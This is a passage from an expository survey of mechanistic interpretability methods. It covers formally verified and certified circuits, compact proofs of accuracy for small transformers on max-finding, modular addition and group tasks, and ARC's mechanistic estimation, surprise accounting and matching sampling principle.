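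The problems they analysed are also stricter than what researchers usually need, because a circuit has to reproduce the output exactly. The analysis leaves open whether allowing small differences would make the search easier. Since transformers contain MLP layers, the results are relevant to searches over their individual neurons, but not directly to searches over whole attention heads, of which there are far fewer.

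### Circuits that hold over a whole range

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs can't prove that it holds for the inputs in between. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces sampling with neural network verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a continuous range of inputs and tries to prove that the outputs always satisfy some condition. A common use is to show that no small change to an image can change its classification.

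One method verifies a circuit by placing a copy of it beside the full network and feeding both the same input. The verifier then has to prove that, for any input in a given range, the two sets of logits never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A second guarantee covers the values that replace activations outside the circuit. The circuit runs on a fixed input while the full network runs on any input in the range, and the full network's activations are used as the replacements. This makes the result depend less on the choice of replacement rule, because the circuit has to work with every activation the network could produce in that range.

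They tested the method on image classifiers for four datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The units were neurons for MNIST. For the other datasets, they were convolutional filters, which are pattern detectors applied across the whole image. For the guarantee about inputs, they ran the same greedy search twice, once checking the circuit on samples and once with the verifier.

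| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held, and they needed at most about three more units on average. The sampled searches took less than a second. In the experiments on replacement values, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the whole range. The verified circuits were about the same size, averaging from about 5 units for TaxiNet to 66 for CIFAR-10. The search for CIFAR-10 took 90 minutes.

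Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality, which they illustrate with a toy network of six components. The first computes x₂, the second and third each compute x₁, the fourth and fifth each compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂ because the two identical pairs cancel and the sixth component has no effect.

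| Grade | Requirement | Example in the toy network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks the circuit | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | 1 |

In the locally minimal example, components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, so removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves component 1, which is enough. The last two examples have no component in common, so even a high grade of minimality doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

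A greedy search, which goes through the components once and drops whatever it can, doesn't always find a subset-minimal circuit. It does if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network violates this condition because component 1 works alone but fails together with component 2.

Hadad and his co-authors prove that their two guarantees together are monotonic under two conditions. The range used for replacement values must include the range of inputs, and for any mixture of activations from different inputs in that range, there must be a single input that could produce it. The second condition is demanding because a network computes its later activations from its earlier ones, so the activations in most mixtures would never occur together.

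The search for the smallest circuit uses sets of components whose removal breaks the network. A working circuit must contain at least one component from each such set, so the size of the smallest selection that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

These guarantees are much stronger than a good average on a test set, but they apply only to chosen neighbourhoods around chosen images, with a chosen tolerance and chosen units. They also concern only whether the outputs match, so the proof doesn't require an explanation of what the circuit's 19 filters do. The networks are standard models from verification research, and Hadad and his co-authors acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

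### Certifying that the circuit stays the same

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead certify that the researcher would have found the same circuit with slightly different examples. A circuit for "dog" that changes when we swap a few photographs may depend more on those photographs than on how the network recognises dogs.

Their procedure works with any discovery method that returns a list of components:

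1. Make many random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on every subset.
3. For each neuron, count how often the method includes it.
4. Keep the neuron if the inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold τ, and reject it if the exclusion rate is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

For every neuron that it keeps or rejects, the decision provably stays the same within a certain number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. This number is

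r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The proof holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because step 3 only estimates the rates. If p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, then r = 5, and each run uses only about a tenth of the examples. Raising τ can't increase r beyond 6, so protecting against more edits requires deleting more of the data in each run.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on four datasets with unusual or altered images, the certified circuits were up to 91% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 45% fewer neurons. This suggests that the unstable neurons were often unhelpful. But the certificate is not evidence of faithfulness, because a discovery method that ignored the examples and always returned the same arbitrary neurons would get a perfect certificate.

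### Proof as a test of an explanation

The guarantees so far certify the circuit. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use proof to judge the explanation. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025) presents this as a general way to grade interpretability research, by whether it helps prove things we want to know about a model.

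A proof in this sense consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof is roughly as long as the record of everything the program computes.

There are always two ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program that computes the bound can return 0, which is correct but useless. Or it can run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. A talk at the Topos Institute (2024) presented a short program that does this. Brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. A good explanation should give a proof that takes much less time than brute force, with a bound close to the true accuracy.

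A proof tests whether an explanation is total because it has to cover every part of the network. When researchers ablate the parts outside a circuit, they replace those parts' values with an average or some other harmless value. In a proof, they have to assume that each unexplained part takes the worst value it could have, which Gross and his co-authors call pessimal ablation. Anything the explanation leaves out therefore either lowers the bound or makes the proof longer.

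An explanation may also include a structural hypothesis, such as a claim that some table of weights follows a simple pattern. The program may use this hypothesis, but it has to measure how far the real weights deviate from the pattern and allow for the difference. If the hypothesis is false, the bound gets worse but remains valid, whereas most of the methods in the previous section could return a good score on a false assumption.

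### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and his co-authors tried this on very small transformers, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 models, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

The models all use about the same mechanism. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. On the input 10, 50, 49, 3, about 77% of the attention should therefore go to 50, 23% to 49, and almost none to 10 and 3. The head then copies what it attends to, so 50 gets the highest logit. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

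They turned this explanation into 102 kinds of proof. The table shows a few of them, with results averaged over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" estimates how many free parameters the explanation leaves to be measured.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
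| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer when all the remaining positions contain 10s or 50s, and also when they contain 49s or 50s, it must give the right answer when they contain a mixture of all three. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 64³ such combinations, which gives the proof its name. The proof also assumes the worst possible order. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

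A sub-cubic proof can't go through all combinations of three numbers, so it has to consider two at a time and add up the worst cases, which may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a logit and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but adding the minimum of each part gives 0 + (−10) = −10.

To avoid this, Gross and his co-authors move the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums. In the example, the first part becomes y − y = 0 and the second becomes 0, so the bound is exact. Without this trick, the bound for the sub-cubic proof in the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

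The proofs in the last two rows use more of the explanation. In the table of attention scores, one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is around 620 times as strong as the next. The proofs keep this pattern and bound the rest. This would save operations over the ordinary sub-cubic proof only in larger models, and it saves none in models this small.

Overall, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds and required more understanding of the mechanism. Gross and his co-authors also compared models while keeping the type of proof the same. The closer a model's attention scores were to a single pattern, the stronger the bound tended to be, as we would expect if the bound measures faithfulness. In the clearest case, closeness to a single pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between models.

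Accuracy only counts right answers, so a proof of 95.3% accuracy doesn't explain what the model does on the other inputs or why it makes its few mistakes. The method allows other scores, but somebody has to choose one. The team also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, partly, they think, because they don't understand how the weights implement copying. The proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight about these models.

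### Modular addition: a missing step in a well-tested explanation

In the next example, trying to write a short proof did lead to a new explanation. The task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives a and b and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo p. The model represents each number a by cos(ka) and sin(ka), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle ka, for a handful of frequencies k. Each frequency is a multiple of 2π/p, so adding p to a gives the same point. In the final step, the model computes a logit for each possible answer c by summing terms proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. The logit is highest when c is the right answer.

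That explanation became a standard success story of the field, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that it describes what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out without saying how the layer turns one into the other.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) then found that some transformers use a different method. In these models, where p is 59, the attention head simply averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies at angle k(a + b)/2, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. They called this the "pizza" algorithm, and the earlier one the "clock". The pizza logits are

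|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance between the midpoint of a and b and the centre of the circle. If a and b are on opposite sides, the midpoint is near the centre, and this frequency gives almost no information about the answer.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. This is again a brute-force proof, which establishes what the layer does but does not explain how.

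Yip and colleagues found from the weights that each neuron works mainly with one frequency k and has its own angle φ. Up to a scaling factor, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It then adds an amount proportional to cos(kc + 2φ) to the logit of each answer c. The angle on the output side is almost exactly twice the angle on the input side, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

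Adding up many such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, with φ going once around the circle, is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

which is the term the network needs. The layer therefore doubles the angle by carrying out an approximate integration. The main model has 512 neurons, and Yip and his co-authors confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

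The new explanation also shortens the proof. The error of a rectangle estimate depends on how steep the curve is and how wide the rectangles are. The slope here is never more than 2, and we can read the widths from the weights. Yip and his co-authors could therefore bound the error in time proportional to the layer's number of parameters, without running the layer on every pair of inputs. They called the bounds non-vacuous, meaning that the guaranteed error was smaller than the average size of the integral. This is a weak standard, and it applies to the nonlinear half of the ReLU function. They handled the linear half separately.

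They also found that real "pizza" models had logits closer to the clock formula than the pizza account predicts. This is because, for each main frequency, the models also use one twice as large, which compensates when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

### Two explanations of the same group network

The integers under modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

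Chughtai and colleagues (2023) claimed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and effectively multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of model on the same task and argued that it sorts rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized sets derived from a smaller group inside the larger one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices do appear, but they only permute a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For S₅, the main example is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The hidden layer has a neuron, or a few working together, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors.

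Suppose the input is x and y and we want the logit for a possible answer z. The network adds up one term for each pair of vectors b and b′:

−(b · Rb′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

Here a is a fixed vector, and R is the matrix for the rearrangement "undo x, then z, then undo y", or x⁻¹zy⁻¹. R leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. In that case, a pair with b = b′ contributes nothing, because the ReLU factor is 0. If b and b′ differ, b · b′ is negative, so with the minus sign in front the term can only raise the logit. For a wrong answer, R moves some of the vectors, so different vectors can line up and lower the logit.

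Wu and his co-authors turn this into a proof by building an idealised network that follows the formula exactly and calculating how far the right answer is ahead of the others. They then bound the difference between the real network and the idealised one. The real network must be right wherever this difference is too small to overturn the lead. The formula depends on x, y and z only through R, so the lead is the same for every pair of inputs.

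For S₅, the proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained models. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful bound faster than brute force from the two earlier explanations alone. Someone might still find a way to get one from those explanations, but the failure is consistent with both having left out part of the structure. It also shows how experiments can support two conflicting explanations when neither is complete.

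### Errors without structure

The proof gave a bound below 95% for the other 55% of the S₅ models. These models may still be accurate. The bound is low either because the explanation misses part of the mechanism, or because the explanation is right about the mechanism but the network also contains small irregularities that the proof can't handle.

Gross and his co-authors met the second problem in their own models. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Replacing this product with its dominant pattern introduces a small error. To save time, they also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each of these errors is small too, but in the proof they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy becomes trivial.

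Such a gap can be large. If we add 10,000 errors, each +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically around 100 in magnitude, but in the worst case it is 10,000. Knowing that each error is small doesn't rule out the worst case, and checking how the errors combine means doing the long calculation that the proof was supposed to avoid.

Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why they cancel out. If so, a low bound doesn't always mean that the explanation is flawed. We could understand everything a network has learned and still have no short proof of its accuracy. The problem would probably be worse in deeper networks, because each layer adds its own errors. All the compact proofs described here are for networks with one attention layer or one hidden layer.

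One response is to keep the proof but use the randomness of the inputs. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* does this for finding the largest number in an input. For each possible largest number M, it bounds the probability that the model gives M the highest logit, then averages these bounds, weighted by how often each M is the largest number. The method works best for long inputs, where listing every case quickly becomes impossible.

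A more radical response is to give up certainty and estimate how the errors combine, assuming they are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, takes this approach in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, using mathematical explanations that don't have to be proofs.

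## Explanations tested by estimating a model's accuracy without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it is unworkable to prove guarantees for large networks, because proofs must cover the worst case and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros. One tenth is still the best guess, and we would revise it if somebody found a pattern.

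ARC calls a guess of this kind a heuristic explanation. It uses whatever structure people have pointed out and assumes there is no other structure. Suppose we want to know how often (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true when each variable is true half the time. If we treat the two brackets as unrelated, we get 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If we notice that both contain x₂, we get 1/8, which is exact.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) estimates the accuracy of a transformer that outputs the largest of several numbers, the same one used in the work on compact proofs. Its argument roughly follows the cubic proof from that work but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimate was much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

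In *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks released in January 2026, ARC equates an explanation of a trained model with a mechanistic estimate of its loss. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's structure rather than generalised from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average output is about 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of 0, with no other information about the network's structure, would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep 0 as its estimate for the rest. To estimate an overall average of 1, it would need a reason why the other inputs behave the same way.

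ARC wants such estimates mainly for rare failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. If we know the three conditions, we can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the estimates.

ARC also doesn't require that people be able to understand the explanation, because it expects most networks to contain structure too complex for a person to follow. The explanation can be as large and as hard to read as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce the estimate. ARC therefore describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

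### Two ways to score an explanation

The simpler score is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computation. ARC compares this with the error of random sampling. If a model is right on a fraction p of inputs, an estimate from N random inputs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For a model with 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 samples typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to do at least as well with the same computation. Since an estimate could be close by luck on one model, ARC averages the error over many copies of the model with noise added to the weights. Averaging over separately trained models would be better but takes more computation.

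The other score, surprise accounting, measures how many coincidences remain unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin toss carries one bit. The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

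ARC demonstrates this on an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If we knew nothing about the circuit, this would seem as unlikely as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads. Each row of the table adds an observation to the row before.

| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
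| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the top and bottom halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps on its own. Together with the last observation, it means that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

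The explanation can take any form. Even a lookup table can be good enough for a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total.

ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select it. For example, selecting one network in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training searches for unusually good weights, so it accounts for some coincidences in them. If more surprise remains than training can account for, we have probably missed some structure. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit on the optimisation, but the actual amount is usually hard to determine.

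### A network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads one number at a time and updates its hidden neurons by the same rule after each:

new hidden values = ReLU(W × old hidden values + v × new number)

At the end, a third set of weights turns the hidden values into one logit per position. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

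The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. Let Δ be the logit for x₁ minus the logit for x₀. Δ should be positive when x₁ is smaller and negative when x₀ is smaller.

ARC first rescales the neurons, without changing what the network computes, so that one neuron receives each number with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. If x₀ is positive, the first neuron then holds x₀ and the second holds 0. After x₁, they hold

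A = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀)

B = ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁)

where a and c come from W, a is between 0 and 1, and c is at least 1. The output weights give Δ = QB − PA, with P and Q positive. There are three cases:

- If x₁ is less than a·x₀, only B is active. Δ is positive, which is right because x₁ is smaller.
- If x₁ is more than c·x₀, only A is active. Δ is negative, which is right because x₀ is smaller.
- In between, both are active, and Δ = (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁. This always has the right sign only if the two coefficients, Pa + Qc and P + Q, are equal.

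If x₀ is negative, the other two weights in W give three similar cases. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two middle regions, where ARC found that the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

This is enough to calculate the error rate. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the right boundary between the two answers is the diagonal x₁ = x₀. The network's boundary has a slope that differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the wrong answers fill two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin, with a total angle of 1/2,048. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle has 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about

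1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC then adds up the surprise of the explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
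- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The researchers are "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding, although they didn't measure the optimisation.

The count may also be slightly too high, because it includes some checks twice. In the outer regions only one neuron is active, so which coefficient is larger depends only on whether a weight in W is larger than 1, which the first 14 bits already cover. Without the duplicate checks, the total would be 36 bits. The difference is small here, but it shows that the score depends on how carefully someone writes out the explanation.

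The explanation also shows how to improve the network. If all the weights in W have size 1 and the output weights are balanced, then A is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B is ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the network is always right.

### Larger networks in the same family

ARC's analysis of the first network was close to brute force, because it went through the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach would take too long and add too many bits of surprise for much longer sequences.

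The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries. The improved two-number network has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the roles of its two neurons, so an analysis of positive x₀ also covers negative x₀. In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, so using them saves work but may introduce error.

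ARC's two estimates for this network rely on different symmetries and use different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, but they are less sure than in the first case. They also used the analysis to build a version of the network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

The network that ARC has not managed to explain reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. The researchers looked for neurons that depend on only a few others and found five whose values they could describe. The table shows the values these neurons would have after the network reads 3, 1, 5 and 2 if the descriptions were exact.

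| Neuron | Approximate value | After 3, 1, 5, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds all earlier ones | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-latest number | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-latest number | 5 − 2 = 3 |

(If all the numbers in question are negative, the network uses 0 as the largest.)

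The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is a running maximum, the largest number so far, and it becomes the value of neuron 2 at the next step. Neurons 6 and 1 each leave one number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. In the example, leaving out the 5 lowers the value from 3 to 1, while leaving out the 1 changes nothing. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

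By the usual standards this is a promising circuit explanation, but ARC considers it incomplete for three reasons:

- It covers five neurons with few connections, and most of the other 11 have many more.
- Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one, so the handmade network doesn't show how the trained one works.
- The descriptions are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the approximation errors affect the output. They matter more for the more complicated neurons.

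As a result, the researchers can't use what they know to get a good estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy. They have challenged others to find a method that matches sampling on this network, and say that doing so for most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough.

### Attempts to meet the challenge

Readers of the LessWrong forum soon made some progress. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 roughly follow a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. He said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

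Another reader, Keane, set every number except the largest two to zero and found that the network then got everything right. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, so the 11 unexplained neurons probably affect its output. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step for each pair of positions the two numbers can take. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0, so a series of steps combines into a single linear map, which is much easier to study.

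This helps explain how the network succeeds, but it doesn't estimate the network's accuracy. If the network is always right when the other eight numbers are zero, its errors on ordinary sequences must depend on those numbers, which this analysis leaves out. Another commenter pointed out that an estimate would also require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while running the network.

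Nobody appears to have met the challenge. In May 2026, when ARC announced a contest for estimating the outputs of untrained networks, it said that good methods for trained networks were hard to design "even for tiny models".

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures more broadly that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if the estimator gets suitable advice. In the main version of this conjecture, the network M with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For instance, c could be the start of a sequence and x the rest. The estimator G estimates μ(c), M's average output over x.

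The matching sampling principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has some advice, for which the following hold at any tolerance ε:

1. G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² inputs:

   E_c[(G(θ, advice, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]

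3. G is mechanistic.

The advice can be at most a fixed multiple of the size of the network. The contexts are needed because, if G only had to estimate one number, the advice could just be that number. There are usually far too many contexts to list an answer for each, so the advice has to contain something more general.

The principle isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". The argument for it is that any difference between a naive estimate and the truth must have a cause or be a coincidence. Suppose the naive estimate is that a logical circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 half of the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. If the cause is that different gates share inputs, the advice can describe this. If only ten of the inputs matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, there may be no further reason. The advice can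 then list those ten inputs, and G can check the combinations.

This last case is also why the principle is limited to matching sampling. When an output depends on many effectively random details, it may be impossible to do much better than checking them. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure.

ARC reports that it has matched sampling on several problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. These results support the conjecture, but the problems are random, so they have no learned structure to explain and need no advice. The principle covers much harder cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would imply we can estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

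### Wide networks with random weights

Their paper proves a case of the principle for MLPs with random weights. The task is to use one particular network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

The method follows the distribution of values through the network, layer by layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. We can calculate this without sampling. The inputs to the next layer are weighted sums of many such outputs, so in a wide network they are also nearly normal, and we can repeat the calculation.

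Small errors remain because the values are not exactly normal and the neurons are correlated. A method called cumulant propagation tracks these errors using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from normal. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K takes longer, but it makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough. In a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

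The best version reaches a given squared error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently strict error target and polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU. Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 gave similar results. The best versions typically needed 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling for the same error with four hidden layers, and about 1,000 times less with two.

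The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as running a network with four hidden layers 5,695 times. Its relative error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always miss.

The estimator's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers the K = 4 estimate was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling. The most important limit is that the networks are untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which every training step would be an inductive step. Training can make specific higher-order cumulants important, and ARC suspects the estimator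 will need advice about which ones to track.

ARC's contest with the platform AIcrowd aims to improve the methods for random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the second uses wider networks with 16 layers and closes on 17 October 2026. The rules allow any method, including sampling. In the first phase, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The method uses the same carefully chosen inputs for every network, so its success explains little about any particular network. ARC accordingly offers a separate prize for improving our understanding, and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*).

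### Whether the advice brings back structural hypotheses

The principle doesn't specify what form the advice should take, so it doesn't assume sparsity, linear features or one mechanism per task. The limit on the advice's length is a weak assumption. ARC argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence if a network had much more structure than its weights could describe.

However, any working estimator needs assumptions about form. It has to accept the advice in some format, and that format determines what kinds of structure the advice can describe. Cumulant propagation, for instance, assumes that the cumulants it doesn't track are small, which is true of wide random networks but may be false after training.

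A false assumption makes the bound in a compact proof weaker but never wrong, whereas it can make a heuristic estimate too high or too low without warning. If the quantity is something like ordinary accuracy, we can test the assumption by checking the estimate against samples. But ARC mainly wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample. For those, our reasons to trust the estimator would have to be that it has worked on other quantities and that people have searched thoroughly for structure it might have missed.

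The advice may also contain claims that the estimator can't check. ARC accepts this because it ultimately wants to produce the advice during training, using a process with access to how the weights came about. If training tried many networks and kept an unusually unlucky one, the advice could record that, even though it might not be evident from the final weights. The accuracy guarantee would then hold on average over training runs, and some individual explanations could still be wrong. ARC has considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, or roughly 432 times for the 432-parameter network.

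### Whether one number can explain a mechanism

An estimate can be right even if the explanation behind it is wrong. In the ten-parameter network, the errors lie in two wedges, one where x₀ is positive and one where it is negative. An explanation that put both wedges on the positive side would give the same overall error rate of 1 in 13,000. We would discover the mistake by checking the estimated error rates for positive and negative x₀ separately.

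The matching sampling principle uses contexts to test an explanation on many questions instead of one. Adding noise to the weights has a similar effect, because the estimate has to stay accurate as the network changes. Surprise accounting counts every unexplained coincidence against the explanation. But the matching sampling principle requires accuracy only on average, so an explanation can still be badly wrong in a rare context.

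A good estimate also doesn't have to identify a circuit. For example, ARC has good estimates for wide random networks, but the calculation doesn't assign a role to any neuron. For the 432-parameter network, ARC can say what five neurons do but can't estimate the accuracy well. Estimates for trained networks might eventually reveal what individual neurons do, but ARC's standard doesn't require this, and ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations.

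## Explaining language models through learned features, and the part left over

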